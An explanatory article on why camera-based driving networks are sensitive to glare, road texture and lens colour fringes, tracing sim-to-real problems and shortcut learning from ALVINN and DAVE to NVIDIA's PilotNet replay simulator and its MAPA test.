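# Why camera-based driving networks are sensitive to glare, road texture and chromatic aberration, and why realistic simulation is hard

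## How a driving network sees the road, and what separates simulated from real images

A driving network is a neural network that takes images from a car's cameras and outputs a steering command or a path for the car to follow. Its output can change with details that a human driver would ignore, such as low sun on the windscreen, a different grain of asphalt, or the coloured fringe that a lens leaves along the edge of a lane marking (chromatic aberration). This is a problem both on the road and in testing. Developers do much of their testing in simulators, and results from a simulator that leaves out such details may not carry over to a real car. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lists road texture, glare and chromatic aberration among the things that can affect real driving and that a simulation may get wrong.

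### From image to steering

Most driving networks learn by imitation. A person drives, the car records the camera images together with the driver's actions, and training adjusts the network until its output matches those actions as closely as possible. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, write the goal of training as

θ* = arg min Σ ℓ(F(oᵢ, cᵢ, θ), aᵢ)

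Here oᵢ is one camera image, cᵢ is a navigation command such as "left" or "straight", aᵢ is the driver's action, F is the network and θ are its adjustable weights. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the driver's action, and in most of their experiments it is the squared difference in steering angle. The formula has no term for lanes or kerbs, so any weights that make the sum small count as good.

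The same steering angle takes two cars along different paths, depending on their geometry, the road surface and its sideways slope. Bojarski and colleagues therefore changed the output of PilotNet, their lane-keeping network, from a steering angle to a trajectory of 100 points spaced a metre apart, which a separate controller follows. Camera-based planners now generally output such points, according to Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*. PilotNet's training labels were at first the driver's own path, and later lane centres that people had marked on the recordings.

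A detector only draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and signs and labels them, and a separate planner works out how to drive. Developers can score a detector without driving anywhere, so much of the research on image quality concerns detectors. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A detector gives each box a confidence value. Lowering the confidence cut-off finds more of the real cars but lets in more false boxes, and average precision summarises that trade-off across all cut-offs for one class of object. mAP is the mean of these values over all classes, with rare classes counting as much as common ones. The variant mAP@50 accepts a box if its overlap with the correct box is at least half of the area the two cover together. These scores don't measure how a car would drive, and missing a parked car far down the street lowers them as much as missing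 the one directly ahead.

### The path of the light

When a car heads west on a summer evening, sunlight strikes the road, and the grain, wear and wetness of the road's surface determine how much light reflects towards the camera. Glare occurs when dust, scratches and the glass itself scatter sunlight at the windscreen and lens, spreading it across the image. Chromatic aberration occurs because the lens bends blue light more than red, which puts the colours of a single edge in slightly different places.

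Behind the lens, a mosaic of tiny red, green and blue filters covers the sensor, so each pixel records the intensity of only one colour as a number. Software then fills in each pixel's two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, adjusts brightness and contrast, sharpens edges and often compresses the image.

The network usually receives a much reduced version of this picture. Codevilla and colleagues started with images of 800 by 600 pixels, cut strips off the top and bottom, and shrank the rest to 200 by 88. An early version of PilotNet used images of 209 by 65 pixels, in which the full moon would be two pixels wide. Before shrinking the image, PilotNet's software corrected each lens's distortion and warped the view to a standard camera position, so that one network could serve several cars.

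Shrinking an image weakens some of the three effects more than others. If an image is shrunk from 800 pixels wide to 200, a colour fringe one pixel wide becomes a faint tint in a single pixel. Fine asphalt grain also averages out, but tar seams and repair patches remain visible, and glare covering half the image is almost unchanged. Networks that take in larger images keep more of the fine detail, whether or not it is useful.

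A simulator has to imitate the whole chain, and it does this with a sensor model. The model takes a description of the scene and the camera and computes the image a real camera would have produced. Haghighi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Review of the Learning-based Camera and Lidar Simulation Methods*, distinguish models that explicitly calculate the physics, including light propagation, surface materials, lens and aperture, from models that learn to produce images from recorded data. Physical models can be very faithful but need a lot of computing, while learned models often need less computing and are less faithful. Even a perfect lens model would still need a good description of the road, down to the roughness of the asphalt.

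### The domain gap

The difference between the images a network was trained or tested on and those it meets in use is called the domain gap, and the name also covers the loss of performance that follows. A little probability makes it more precise. Let s be a scene (the street, the objects on it and where they stand) and x an image. Then

p(x) = ∫ p(x|s) p(s) ds

The term p(s) is how often each scene s occurs, and p(x|s) is how likely each image x is given that scene. Multiplying the two and summing over all scenes gives p(x), the overall distribution of images. Simulation and reality each have their own p(x).

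A difference in p(s) is the content gap. If delivery vans block the lane every few hundred metres in a real city but almost never in the simulated one, a network trained in simulation gets little practice at driving round them, however good the graphics. A difference in p(x|s) is the appearance gap. The van and the street may be the same, but the simulated asphalt is an even grey where the real asphalt has patches, oil stains and a sheen. Researchers worked on appearance first. *Meta-Sim* (2019) argued that content also accounts for part of the gap between simulated and real images, and aimed to learn realistic arrangements of objects for a simulator.

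The line between the two gaps depends on what s includes. In *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE*, Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues (2023) describe a scene only by the classes of its objects and the boxes around them, so everything else, including lighting, counts as appearance. *Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) also counts lighting as appearance, along with texture, colour and reflectance. But s could equally include the position of the sun. Glare would then contribute to both gaps, because a simulator may generate too few drives into a low sun and may also render the stray light incorrectly, and correcting one fault would not correct the other.

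The combined effect can be large. Prabhu and colleagues report that a car detector trained on labelled images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* reached an mAP@50 of 41.8 on Cityscapes, a set of photographs of city streets, against 62.1 for one trained on labelled Cityscapes images. That 20-point gap reflects differences in content as well as appearance (Californian-style boulevards are not German side streets), so it does not measure how much detection would improve with better rendering alone. Open-source simulators are still likely to have a substantial appearance gap because, as Pasios and Nikolaidis (2025) point out in *CARLA2Real*, they use low-cost, lower-quality models of objects and older game engines without real-time ray tracing, which follows individual light rays through a scene.

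### Shortcuts

This matters mainly because networks can rely on cues that human drivers don't use. Relying on any cue that predicts the right answer in the training images lowers the loss, whether or not the cue has anything to do with the task. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut if it works on the training and test images but does not hold in general.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned position rather than shape. The paper also gives a less artificial example, a classifier that recognises cows on grass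 but fails on a cow at the beach.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers can also learn from useful cues that people cannot see. They altered ordinary photographs imperceptibly, just enough for an existing classifier to assign each one to a wrong class, and then relabelled each photograph with that wrong class. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with a dog marked "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained on it classified unaltered photographs with good accuracy. The network must have learned from the imperceptible changes, since nothing visible in the training images supported their labels.

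Cameras leave faint patterns in their images. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, found that photographs of different subjects tend to be taken with different camera settings. In a large web collection, for example, football pictures have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test whether networks use such links, they recompressed a standard set of photographs so that each class tended to have its own JPEG setting, and varied how reliable this link was. The more reliable the link, the more changing the compression disrupted recognition. The network's internal features also came to contain more information about camera make and aperture, which the researchers had not manipulated. Training with random blur, colour changes and greyscale conversion reduced the sensitivity considerably.

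These were general-purpose image networks, so applying the finding to driving is an inference, though a small one. Suppose one recording car supplied most of the footage of winding roads, and its lens left slightly stronger colour fringes than the other cars' lenses. Fringes would then predict bends, and training would reward a network for using them. NVIDIA's team had a similar problem with a network that picked up pixel-level traces of the team's own test software, which no human could see.

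Scenery can have the same effect. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CADET* that a network may learn to slow down near a particular building facade because drivers in the recordings often slowed down there. They audited an existing planner, SparseDrive, by deleting detected road users one at a time and measuring how far the planned path moved. On average, road users that could physically matter moved it 9.5 times as far as irrelevant ones, but in some single frames an irrelevant road user shifted the plan as strongly as a relevant one. Removing such dependencies changed the standard error scores by less than 10 cm, so a developer looking only at those scores would have been unlikely to notice them.

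### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

These scores come from an open-loop test, which compares the network's output with a reference on fixed images. In a closed-loop test, the network drives the car, so its output determines the next image.

For example, a car might travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road while its network steers the front wheels 0.1° too far to the right on every image. In an open-loop test, each new image comes from the human's drive, with the car back in the middle of the lane, so the error on each frame and the average error both stay at 0.1°, however long the test runs.

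When the network steers a car with 2.8 metres between the axles, a constant steering error of 0.1° bends the car's path into a very wide circle. The distance from the lane centre grows with the square of time, reaching about 12 cm after one second, 50 cm after two and 1.1 metres after three. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 90 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in under three seconds.

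That calculation assumes that the network does not react to its own drift, but a good network does. If it steers back by half a degree for every metre off-centre, the same bias leaves the car running steadily about 20 cm to the right, which would not count as a failure. The outcome therefore depends on whether the network has learned to recover. Human drivers rarely drift far, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovery. Bojarski and colleagues observed that PilotNet had trouble returning to the correct path when they trained it only on views aligned with that path, and they added warped images that showed the road as if the car had strayed.

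Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state the general result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher encountered can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps once it acts for itself. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is up to 10 expected mistakes, rather than the 0.1 found by multiplying ε by T. In this worst case, one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and so to more mistakes.

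The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. Codevilla and colleagues note that random errors from frame to frame make a car wobble slightly around the right path, while a lasting bias to one side ends in a crash. By that reasoning, an image effect that pushes the steering the same way for several seconds, as a low sun might, is more dangerous than sensor noise with the same average error. They also trained 45 networks and drove them in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Among the better half, steering error on forward-facing images correlated only weakly with driving success (0.39 in absolute value). Adding images from cameras pointed to the sides, which resemble the view from a car that has drifted off course, raised the correlation to 0.77. Two of the networks had similar errors, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them.

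Newer open-loop scores do better, within limits. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, takes a four-second plan made from a recorded frame and checks whether it would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found that NAVSIM scores ranked eight methods in nearly the same order as a closed-loop test in CARLA (a rank correlation of 0.90). Distance from the human path had no reliable relation to driving quality in a sample of seven. Both samples are tiny, and even a correct ranking does not show whether the best method can drive.

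In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested leading driving models on ordinary turns at junctions. Four of them planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully on NAVSIM's fixed frames. In three photorealistic closed-loop simulators, the same four passed between 9 and 68%, depending on model and simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. On straight road, most models steered a drifting car back. They had much less room for error inside a junction, where turning the car by 4° at the entry made them fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed. Gao and colleagues also found that flaws in the rendered images did not explain the failures, so a network can fail in simulation for reasons that better graphics would not fix.

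## The first learned drivers: synthetic roads and the low sun, 1988 to 2006

Simulated images have been a problem for learned driving since it began. Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, trained a neural network on computer-generated pictures of roads. His 1988 paper *ALVINN* (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) reported that the network steered a converted Chevrolet van along a path through a wooded part of the campus.

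### Training on synthetic roads

Pomerleau started with synthetic roads because the network needed examples of many roads in many conditions. These would have been hard to film, and any change in the camera's position would have meant filming them all again. He wrote a program that drew a stretch of road from above and projected it into the view of the van's camera. According to his 1992 thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance*, the program had nearly 200 adjustable settings, including the road's width and curvature, the unevenness of its brightness, the direction and darkness of shadows, and the size and position of saturated spots, where the picture is too bright to hold any detail. Even this early simulator therefore accounted for road surface and strong light, though crudely.

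Generating 1,200 images took a workstation about six hours, and training took another 45 minutes on a supercomputer. The first version of the network, which also used a laser range finder, drove the 400-metre path at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a network trained on synthetic images later drove the van at up to 1.8 metres per second, in conditions that included snow and rain.

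The results looked even better in simulation. On new synthetic images, the network came within two steering steps of the right answer about 90% of the time, and in a closed-loop test it drove for many miles without leaving the simulated road. The input was only 30 by 32 pixels, and Pomerleau found real and simulated images hard to tell apart at that size.

Networks trained on these images still often drove poorly on real roads. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* gives an example in which a sharp bend confused the network when the synthetic roads were less curved than the test road. This is a content gap, because the training set lacked sharp bends and more realistic drawing would not have added them. Pomerleau did not separately measure the appearance gap, which may have been fairly small for fine detail because each input pixel represented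 a 16-by-16 block of camera pixels.

A synthetic image of a single-lane path is easy to draw, but Pomerleau also concluded that multi-lane and off-road scenes would need "prohibitively complex" generators.

### Live images and shifted views

He replaced the synthetic images with what he called training "on-the-fly", in which the network learned by imitation from live camera images while a person drove the van. By then the network itself had become simpler. Its 960 input pixels all fed 5 hidden units, which fed 30 output units ranging from sharp left to sharp right, with just under 5,000 connections in all. The training target was a smooth hill of activity centred on the correct direction. For a unit d steps from the centre, the target value was

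x = exp(−d²/10)

and the van steered towards the middle of the hill that the network produced. A slightly different view of the road then called for only a slightly different output, which made the task easier to learn.

Live training had two weaknesses. Recordings of good driving usually contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, and a long straight at the end of a training run could make the network forget how to take bends. Pomerleau considered asking the driver to swerve on purpose, but swerving in traffic is dangerous, and someone would have had to switch learning off whenever the van headed for the verge. He used software to produce the swerves instead.

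The software computed 14 extra views from each camera image, each showing the road as if the van stood further left or right or pointed in a slightly different direction. In one version the shifts were up to 1.25 metres and the rotations up to 6° either way. For each pixel of a new view, the software assumed the ground was flat, worked out which point on it the pixel would show, and copied that point's value from the original image.

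Each view also needed its own steering label. The software assumed that the driver was heading for a point on the road some way ahead, about as far as the van would travel in two to three seconds, and calculated the arc that would bring the displaced van to the same point. Suppose that driving straight ahead for a distance l would leave the van a distance d to one side of the target. The radius of the correcting arc is then

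r = (l² + d²) / 2d

If the driver is going straight towards a point 10 metres ahead, a view shifted half a metre to the right gets the label "turn left with a radius of about 100 metres".

The original image and its 14 variants then replaced 15 of the 200 examples in a memory buffer. The network trained once on all 200 before the camera supplied the next image. About 50 rounds were enough, which took roughly five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour.

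Pomerleau tested the benefit of shifted views and a buffer on 100 metres of path, after training that ended in a long right-hand bend. A network trained only on the live images soon drove off the right side. One trained with shifted views but no buffer stayed on the path, averaging 29 cm right of centre with a standard deviation of 63 cm. With both, the average offset fell to 3 cm and the standard deviation to 15 cm. The test covered only one short stretch of path, but the differences were large, and NVIDIA's engineers later used shifted views for PilotNet.

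The warping also introduced a false cue. Moving the viewpoint to the right exposes a strip of ground outside the camera's original view. Pomerleau's software at first filled each missing pixel from the nearest visible point on the ground, which smeared the painted edge line sideways. The length of the smear correlated with the correct steering direction, so the network learned to depend on it and drove badly on real roads, where there was no smear. He changed the software to extend lines parallel to the van's heading, and a network trained that way made 37% less steering error on 100 real images.

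Real images also brought real light. A shadow darkens the ground but leaves its colour roughly the same, so dividing a pixel's blue value by the sum of its red, green and blue values removes most of the shadow. In practice this overcorrected. Shaded ground receives bluish light from the sky, and the camera was relatively more sensitive to blue in dim light, so shadows came out too bright. Pomerleau therefore added back the plain blue value, in which shadows are dark, and the two errors nearly cancelled:

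p = B/255 + B/(R + G + B)

Here p is the pixel's value before the final scaling of brightness. A network that received the three colours separately learned a similar weighting by itself, but took six times as long to train.

Snow was harder because it reversed the contrast in the processed images, where a bare road looked brighter than its surroundings. A network trained on live images from only one of these conditions, with or without snow, could not drive in the other. The synthetic images had included both light and dark roads, and a single network had learned to handle both, though more slowly. Live training was more realistic but lost some variety, because five minutes of driving contain only one kind of weather.

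### The ditch and the guardrail

The best-known failure from this work happened on a dirt road with blurred edges and a distinct ditch along its right side. The network learned to drive the road in one direction without difficulty, but when the van came back the other way, it swerved from side to side. Pomerleau examined the hidden units and found only weak detectors for the road itself, which were enough to keep the van on the road but not to keep it steady. The network had relied mainly on the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

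The ditch was a shortcut in the sense used earlier, but a reasonable one, because it was plainly visible and ran parallel to the road. A human driver might well have used it too, but would also know that a ditch on the left marks the edge of a road. Nothing in the training images had required the network to learn this. Pomerleau's diagnosis depends on his reading of the hidden units, because driving back the other way also changes the direction of the light, and he describes no run in which only the ditch changed. His reading is plausible, especially since he found the same behavior on a highway and tested it more thoroughly there.

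The highway network had trained on about two miles of road with grass on the left. The grass appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the image, and its size was a good guide to how far left the van was. The steering error on 32 test images with a guardrail in that corner was more than double the average for the test set. Pomerleau judged that the network would have driven off the road there.

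His first remedy, adding random noise to every pixel, made the steering worse because the noise hid the thin lane lines but left the big patch of grass visible. He then had the software alter whole features. Three out of every four times it presented an image, it either changed the brightness of an existing patch or added a new one, usually towards the upper corners. After this training, the error on guardrail images was about the same as on the rest. On the road, a network trained without the altered images had driven about four miles before a bridge with concrete barriers made it swerve. The best run with them was 21.2 miles and ended where the road's width changed. These were single runs in uncontrolled traffic, so the ratio between them means little, but the guardrail test also supports the conclusion that the altered images helped.

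Pomerleau also explained why more footage of the same kind might not have solved the problem. Grass on the left is a good cue for nearly all of a long drive and fails only at the occasional bridge. A network trained to minimise its total error can therefore do well by using the grass everywhere, even if its errors on the few bridge images are large.

### DAVE and the low sun

The next learned driver in this line was DAVE (DARPA Autonomous Vehicle), a radio-controlled toy truck. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the project, which ran from September 2003 to June 2004, according to its page at NYU (New York University). *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning*, by LeCun, Muller and colleagues, describes a vehicle 50 cm long with two colour cameras behind a clear plastic window. It sent video to a nearby computer, which sent back steering commands.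 Its task was to drive straight across parks, back gardens and building sites, with no road to follow, and steer around obstacles.

DAVE's network was convolutional, meaning it slid small filters across the image and used the same weights at every position. This gave it 3.15 million connections but only about 72,000 adjustable weights, so it could take in two images of 149 by 58 pixels without needing an impractical amount of training data. Its two outputs stood for left and right.

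The team gave the network input from only one moment at each step, to keep it from learning a shortcut. Drivers hold a turn for a while, so the current rate of turn predicts the next steering command very well, and a network can work out that rate from a sequence of images. LeCun and colleagues expected that a network trained on sequences would continue whatever turn it was making and drive in circles. They argued this from the data and did not test it.

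DAVE's developers trained its network on 95,000 image pairs from a winter when, they noted, the sun was very low. On 32,000 test pairs, its choice of left, right or straight differed from the human driver's 35.8% of the time. That figure overstates the failures, since a robot can often pass a tree on either side, but the driving was still unreliable. NVIDIA later reported that DAVE averaged about 20 metres between crashes in complex environments.

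Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004), the project's final report, reports how much the second camera helped. A network given the same camera's image twice agreed with the driver on 62.7% of test frames, compared with 64.1% for a network given images from both cameras. The team could set up indoor scenes that only the two-camera network handled, so that network had learned something about depth. In most outdoor scenes, though, the appearance of things in a single image seems to have been enough to steer by.

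Strongly textured objects on the ground did not distract DAVE from the correct response, but the sun did. LeCun and colleagues write in a picture caption that the robot "occasionally" made wrong decisions with the sun in view, and that it seemed to drive systematically towards the sun whenever the sun was low on the horizon. When Bojarski and colleagues, who included some of the original team, reprinted the caption in 2020, "occasionally" had become "frequently". Neither version includes a count of trials. The other evidence is a pair of video clips on the NYU page. In one, the robot avoids a shrub and heads for the bright sun. In the other, according to the caption, the sun throws the robot off at first, but once the sun has disappeared behind an obstacle, the robot avoids the obstacle.

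The team did not explain why DAVE drove towards the sun. They did report that its cameras adjusted their brightness automatically, so when the robot faced the sun, everything else in the images became very dark and obstacles were hard to see. This could explain why DAVE would miss an obstacle, but not why it would turn towards the light. LeCun and colleagues also show the network steering correctly in a backlit scene with very different brightness settings in the two cameras, so darkness alone did not always make it fail.

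The network may have learned a shortcut, treating brightness as a sign of a clear path. Gaps between obstacles often show open sky, and in a darkened picture the sun would be the brightest area. This is a guess that nobody on the project tested. Given the season, the training data may have included low sun, but the team did not count how many frames faced it.

The window may also have contributed. Net-Scale Technologies reports that the camera lenses scratched the plastic, leaving a fuzzy spot in the middle of the image, and scratches spread sunlight. But the report mentions the scratches only as a possible reason for poor results in a separate learning experiment. The clip in which the sun disappears does not show which effect was responsible, because hiding the sun removes the bright spot, the stray light and the darkening all at once. Adding a bright disc to ordinary frames, and separately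 darkening frames without one, would have shown which of them affected the steering.

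## Testing on replayed video: NVIDIA's PilotNet, 2015 to 2020

Two of DAVE's developers, Urs Muller and Beat Flepp, joined the chip maker NVIDIA in February 2015 to find out whether a network like DAVE's could steer a full-sized car on public roads. Their group in Holmdel, New Jersey, built PilotNet and eventually tested it on recorded video instead of computer graphics. Recorded video keeps the real asphalt, glare and lens faults that a simulator would have to imitate. In 2019, however, the team discovered that networks had been scoring better on its tests by detecting how the software had warped the video.

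### One front camera

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of PilotNet, a convolutional network with about 250,000 adjustable weights. It took images from a single front camera and output 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r itself would be infinite on a straight road. By 2020 the network was more complex and output the 100-point path described earlier.

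Early versions took a 209-by-65-pixel crop that covered 53° from left to right. The team put its top edge at the horizon because the sky matters little for steering. The crop also removed the sun from nearly every image, which may have kept PilotNet from driving towards it as DAVE did. But cropping doesn't prevent the windscreen from scattering light downwards, the road from reflecting it, or the camera from darkening the whole picture.

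Before they had a car that a computer could steer, the engineers tried the network on a Husky, a small wheeled robot, on a bicycle path. The robot drove a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They had trained the network on views shifted sideways, like Pomerleau's, but not on views in which the vehicle pointed the wrong way. Once they added those, the robot stayed on the path.

A Lincoln MKZ with computer-controlled steering arrived in February 2016. By late March the team had about 72 hours of driving data, mostly from New Jersey, some of it with glare from a low sun reflecting off the road and scattering in the windscreen. PilotNet's training therefore included glare from the start. On a typical local drive the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns, but the team published no separate result for the sunny stretches.

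### Las Vegas, January 2017

The most direct account of light and scenery degrading PilotNet's driving comes from a public demonstration at the Consumer Electronics Show (CES), which Bojarski and colleagues described in 2020. Just before Christmas 2016, during an unusual spell of rain, NVIDIA set up a closed course in Las Vegas with paved, gravel and grass surfaces and movable construction obstacles. The team tuned the network with data from the course. When the rain stopped and the sun came out, the car drove worse. Then, shortly before the show opened, the fencing and banners around the course changed, and the car failed to stay in its lane. The team fixed both problems by recording more data with the new light and surroundings and retraining the network on site.

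The companies' announcements did not mention this. NVIDIA (2017) described PilotNet as a network that understands its changing environment, and promised to modify the course during the demonstration. Audi (2017), whose Q7 also drove there, said the system could handle changing weather and light, day and night, including the strongest natural light. Allinson (2017) repeated the claim on a robotics news site in *Audi demonstrates autonomous driving tech with AI*.

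The retrained cars may well have managed all of that on this one course. Kurczewski (2017), in *We Drive Deep-Learning Audi at CES 2017*, found that the Audi handled two laps and a barrier in its path without trouble, although the steering seemed fussy at times. An Audi manager said that four days earlier the car "didn't know anything". But hours before that ride, NVIDIA's Lincoln had to brake hard to avoid leaving the course, which is hard to reconcile with the team's later statement that the car drove well throughout the event.

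Nobody ran a controlled test in Las Vegas, so the reason for the first decline is unclear. Sunshine creates hard shadows and glare, but it also dries the ground, so the light and the look of the surface probably changed together. The second decline is easier to interpret, because on one short course the position of a banner can predict the steering about as well as the edge of the lane does, much as the ditch did for Pomerleau's van. The team could highlight the parts of an image that most influenced PilotNet's path, but published no highlighted images from this course. Retraining with a second set of fencing made the banner cue less reliable and should have weakened the network's dependence on it, but nobody tested this with a third set.

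### Three influences that nobody separated

Bojarski and colleagues cite road textures, glare "or even chromatic aberration" as a reason not to simply use a synthetic simulator. They add that making a photo-realistic simulation is itself a challenge.

This is the team's judgement from experience. The team did not vary the three influences one at a time or report how far any of them moved PilotNet's path. The trouble in Las Vegas lends some support to the claim about light, but none of the team's published tests provides evidence about chromatic aberration. NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System*, a shorter account for developers, repeats the statement almost word for word but leaves out the trouble in Las Vegas.

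Bojarski and colleagues also depart from the usual explanation of chromatic aberration, which is that the lens causes it. They attribute it to the camera capturing red, green and blue at different speeds. If a camera recorded the colours at slightly different moments, fringes would appear on things that move across the image, so they would grow with the car's speed and vanish when it stopped. Lens fringes depend on where an edge falls in the image and remain when the car is parked, so a simulator would need to model the two effects separately.

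### Driving inside a recording

NVIDIA's alternative was a replay simulator called the Augmented Resimulator. It runs a closed-loop test on video from a real drive, repeating these steps:

1. The software takes the simulated car's current position and finds the closest frame in the recording.
2. A viewpoint transform warps that frame to show roughly what the camera would have seen from the simulated position and heading.
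3. PilotNet receives the warped image and outputs a path.
4. A controller steers along the path, and the software calculates where the car ends up a moment later.
5. If a wheel touches a lane boundary, the software records a failure. If the car has strayed too far from the recorded path for the warp to work, the software puts it back in the centre.

The failure rule needed some work. In 2016 the simulator counted an intervention whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane centre. It assumed that a real takeover would last six seconds and calculated, for N interventions in T seconds,

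autonomy = (1 − 6N/T) × 100%

Ten interventions in ten minutes therefore gave 90%. If takeovers on the road also lasted six seconds, the 98% from the early road tests would mean about one takeover every five minutes. By 2020, people had marked the left and right lane boundaries on the test recordings, which allowed the stricter wheel-on-the-line rule. The main score had also become the mean distance between failures.

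Replayed video has large advantages over a synthetic simulator. The team doesn't have to design a city or model the asphalt, and it can replay the exact stretch of road where a real car failed.

The Resimulator cannot change the time of day, or take a turn or exit that the recorded car did not take. Testing whether a network that can drive a road at noon can also drive it at sunset requires a recording made at sunset. The noon and sunset recordings would also differ in traffic and shadows, so replay alone could not have isolated the effect of glare. Other cars in the video repeat their recorded movements, even if the simulated car swerves towards them.

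Shifting the view also makes the glare slightly wrong, because the warp treats everything below the horizon as if it were painted on the road. If the car really moved half a metre to the right, haze from a dirty windscreen would stay in the same place in the image, but the warp slides it sideways with the asphalt behind it. The warp moves colour fringes in the same way, although their width should depend on their position in the image. These errors are probably small for shifts of a few tens of centimetres. The errors in the shape of upright objects are much larger.

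### The flat-ground error

Warping an image correctly requires the distance to everything in it. PilotNet's software lacked those distances, so it treated everything below the horizon as flat ground and everything above it as infinitely far away. The resulting error is easy to calculate.

Let the camera be at height h above a level road, with a focal length of f pixels. A point at distance Z ahead and height y above the road (with y less than h) appears below the horizon by

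v = f·(h − y)/Z pixels

If the camera moves sideways by d, the point should move across the image by f·d/Z pixels, whatever its height. The software knows only v. Assuming that the point lies on the ground, it calculates a distance of

Z′ = f·h/v = Z·h/(h − y)

This is too large for anything above the ground. The software therefore moves the point by f·d/Z′, which is f·d·(h − y)/(Z·h), and falls short of the correct shift by

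f·d·y/(Z·h)

If a camera 1.5 metres above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shifts half a metre sideways, a parked car's door handle 1 metre above the road and 20 metres ahead should move 25 pixels in the image. The software places the handle 60 metres away and moves it only 8.3 pixels, an error of nearly 17. Shrinking the image to PilotNet's input size reduces the error to about three and a half pixels. The software correctly moves a point on the road under the handle the full 25 pixels, but it doesn't move anything higher than the camera.

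A lamp post therefore tilts, because its foot moves while the part at the horizon stays in place. The tangent of its angle from the vertical is d/h, so the angle does not depend on the post's distance or the focal length. With these numbers, every upright post below the horizon leans by about 18° towards the side to which the car has supposedly moved. A shift of 10 cm gives a lean of about 4°. Anyone who knows the camera's height can calculate the shift from a post's lean.

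Other work in computer vision uses the same relation. *Deep Planar Parallax for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023) derives a general version, in which the misalignment left after a flat-road warp depends on a point's height above the road divided by its distance, and uses that ratio to recover distance. *Gamma-from-Mono* (2025) also builds on the relation to estimate distance and height from a car's camera. The leftover misalignment is regular enough to carry information that a network trained on warped images can learn to use.

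### Networks that followed the warping

In 2016, Bojarski and colleagues wrote that the distortions "don't pose a big problem for network training". For about three years that seemed right, because new versions of the network that scored better in simulation also drove better on the road. Starting in mid-2019, more training data and changes to the network's design and data sampling kept increasing the distance between failures in simulation, but the real car became less stable.

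The first clue came by accident, when some recordings of lane changes ended up in the simulated tests. Networks trained only to stay in lane performed the lane changes perfectly. They were responding to the warping, since the view of the road gave them no reason to leave the lane. When the recorded driver moves left and the simulated car goes straight, the distance between them grows, so the software has to warp each frame more and the posts lean further. A network that steers towards where the image is least distorted will follow the driver into the next lane.

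The networks learned to do this in training. At the time, the correct answer for each training image was the path that the human had driven. Unwarped images were therefore always paired with continuing on the same path, and images warped by 40 cm with moving back 40 cm. The distortion predicted the answer exactly, on any road and in any light, so it was a more dependable cue than worn or missing lane markings.

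The Resimulator used the same transform, so the shortcut worked there too. The recorded driver nearly always stayed in lane, and so did a network that steered back to the recorded path. Real roads lack this distortion, so a network that relies on it has no cue that the car is off course. That would explain the less stable driving, although the team does not state this last step explicitly.

The engineers had also unintentionally made the problem worse by keeping whatever changes raised the simulated score. Any change that made a network more sensitive to the distortion would have looked like an improvement. Bojarski and colleagues compare this in hindsight to a training process in which people adjust the design instead of an algorithm adjusting the weights. Pomerleau had found a very similar fault in ALVINN, with its smeared edge lines.

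Leaning posts cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the team also saw it on synthetic images of a flat world, where y is zero everywhere and the flat-ground error disappears. Bojarski and colleagues suspect that the network detected the warp in those images from pixel-level effects too subtle for a person to see. One possibility is the slight blur that appears when software recalculates an image on a shifted grid of pixels. If so, even a perfect three-dimensional model of the street would have removed the obvious distortions but left a cue that the network could use.

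### The MAPA test

The team then designed a test for the fault, which it called model affinity to perturbation artifacts (MAPA). A driver recorded the same route on New Jersey's Garden State Parkway twice, first keeping close to the left edge of the lane and then to its right edge. PilotNet drove both recordings in the Resimulator. A network that steers by the road should take the same position in the lane both times, but one that steers by the distortion should drift towards the side where the human drove.

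Let nₗ and nᵣ be the network's average distance from the lane centre, in metres, on the left-hand and right-hand recordings, with left counting as positive. Let a be the average of the two, and let pₗ and pᵣ be the human driver's average distances. The score is

MAPA = ½ · |(nₗ − a)/pₗ + (nᵣ − a)/pᵣ| × 100%

In the team's example, the human drives 1 metre to the left and then 1 metre to the right, and the network ends up half a metre to the left and then half a metre to the right. The average a is zero, each fraction is 0.5, and the score is 50%. When the human drives equally far to each side, the formula reduces to the gap between the network's two paths divided by the gap between the human's two paths.

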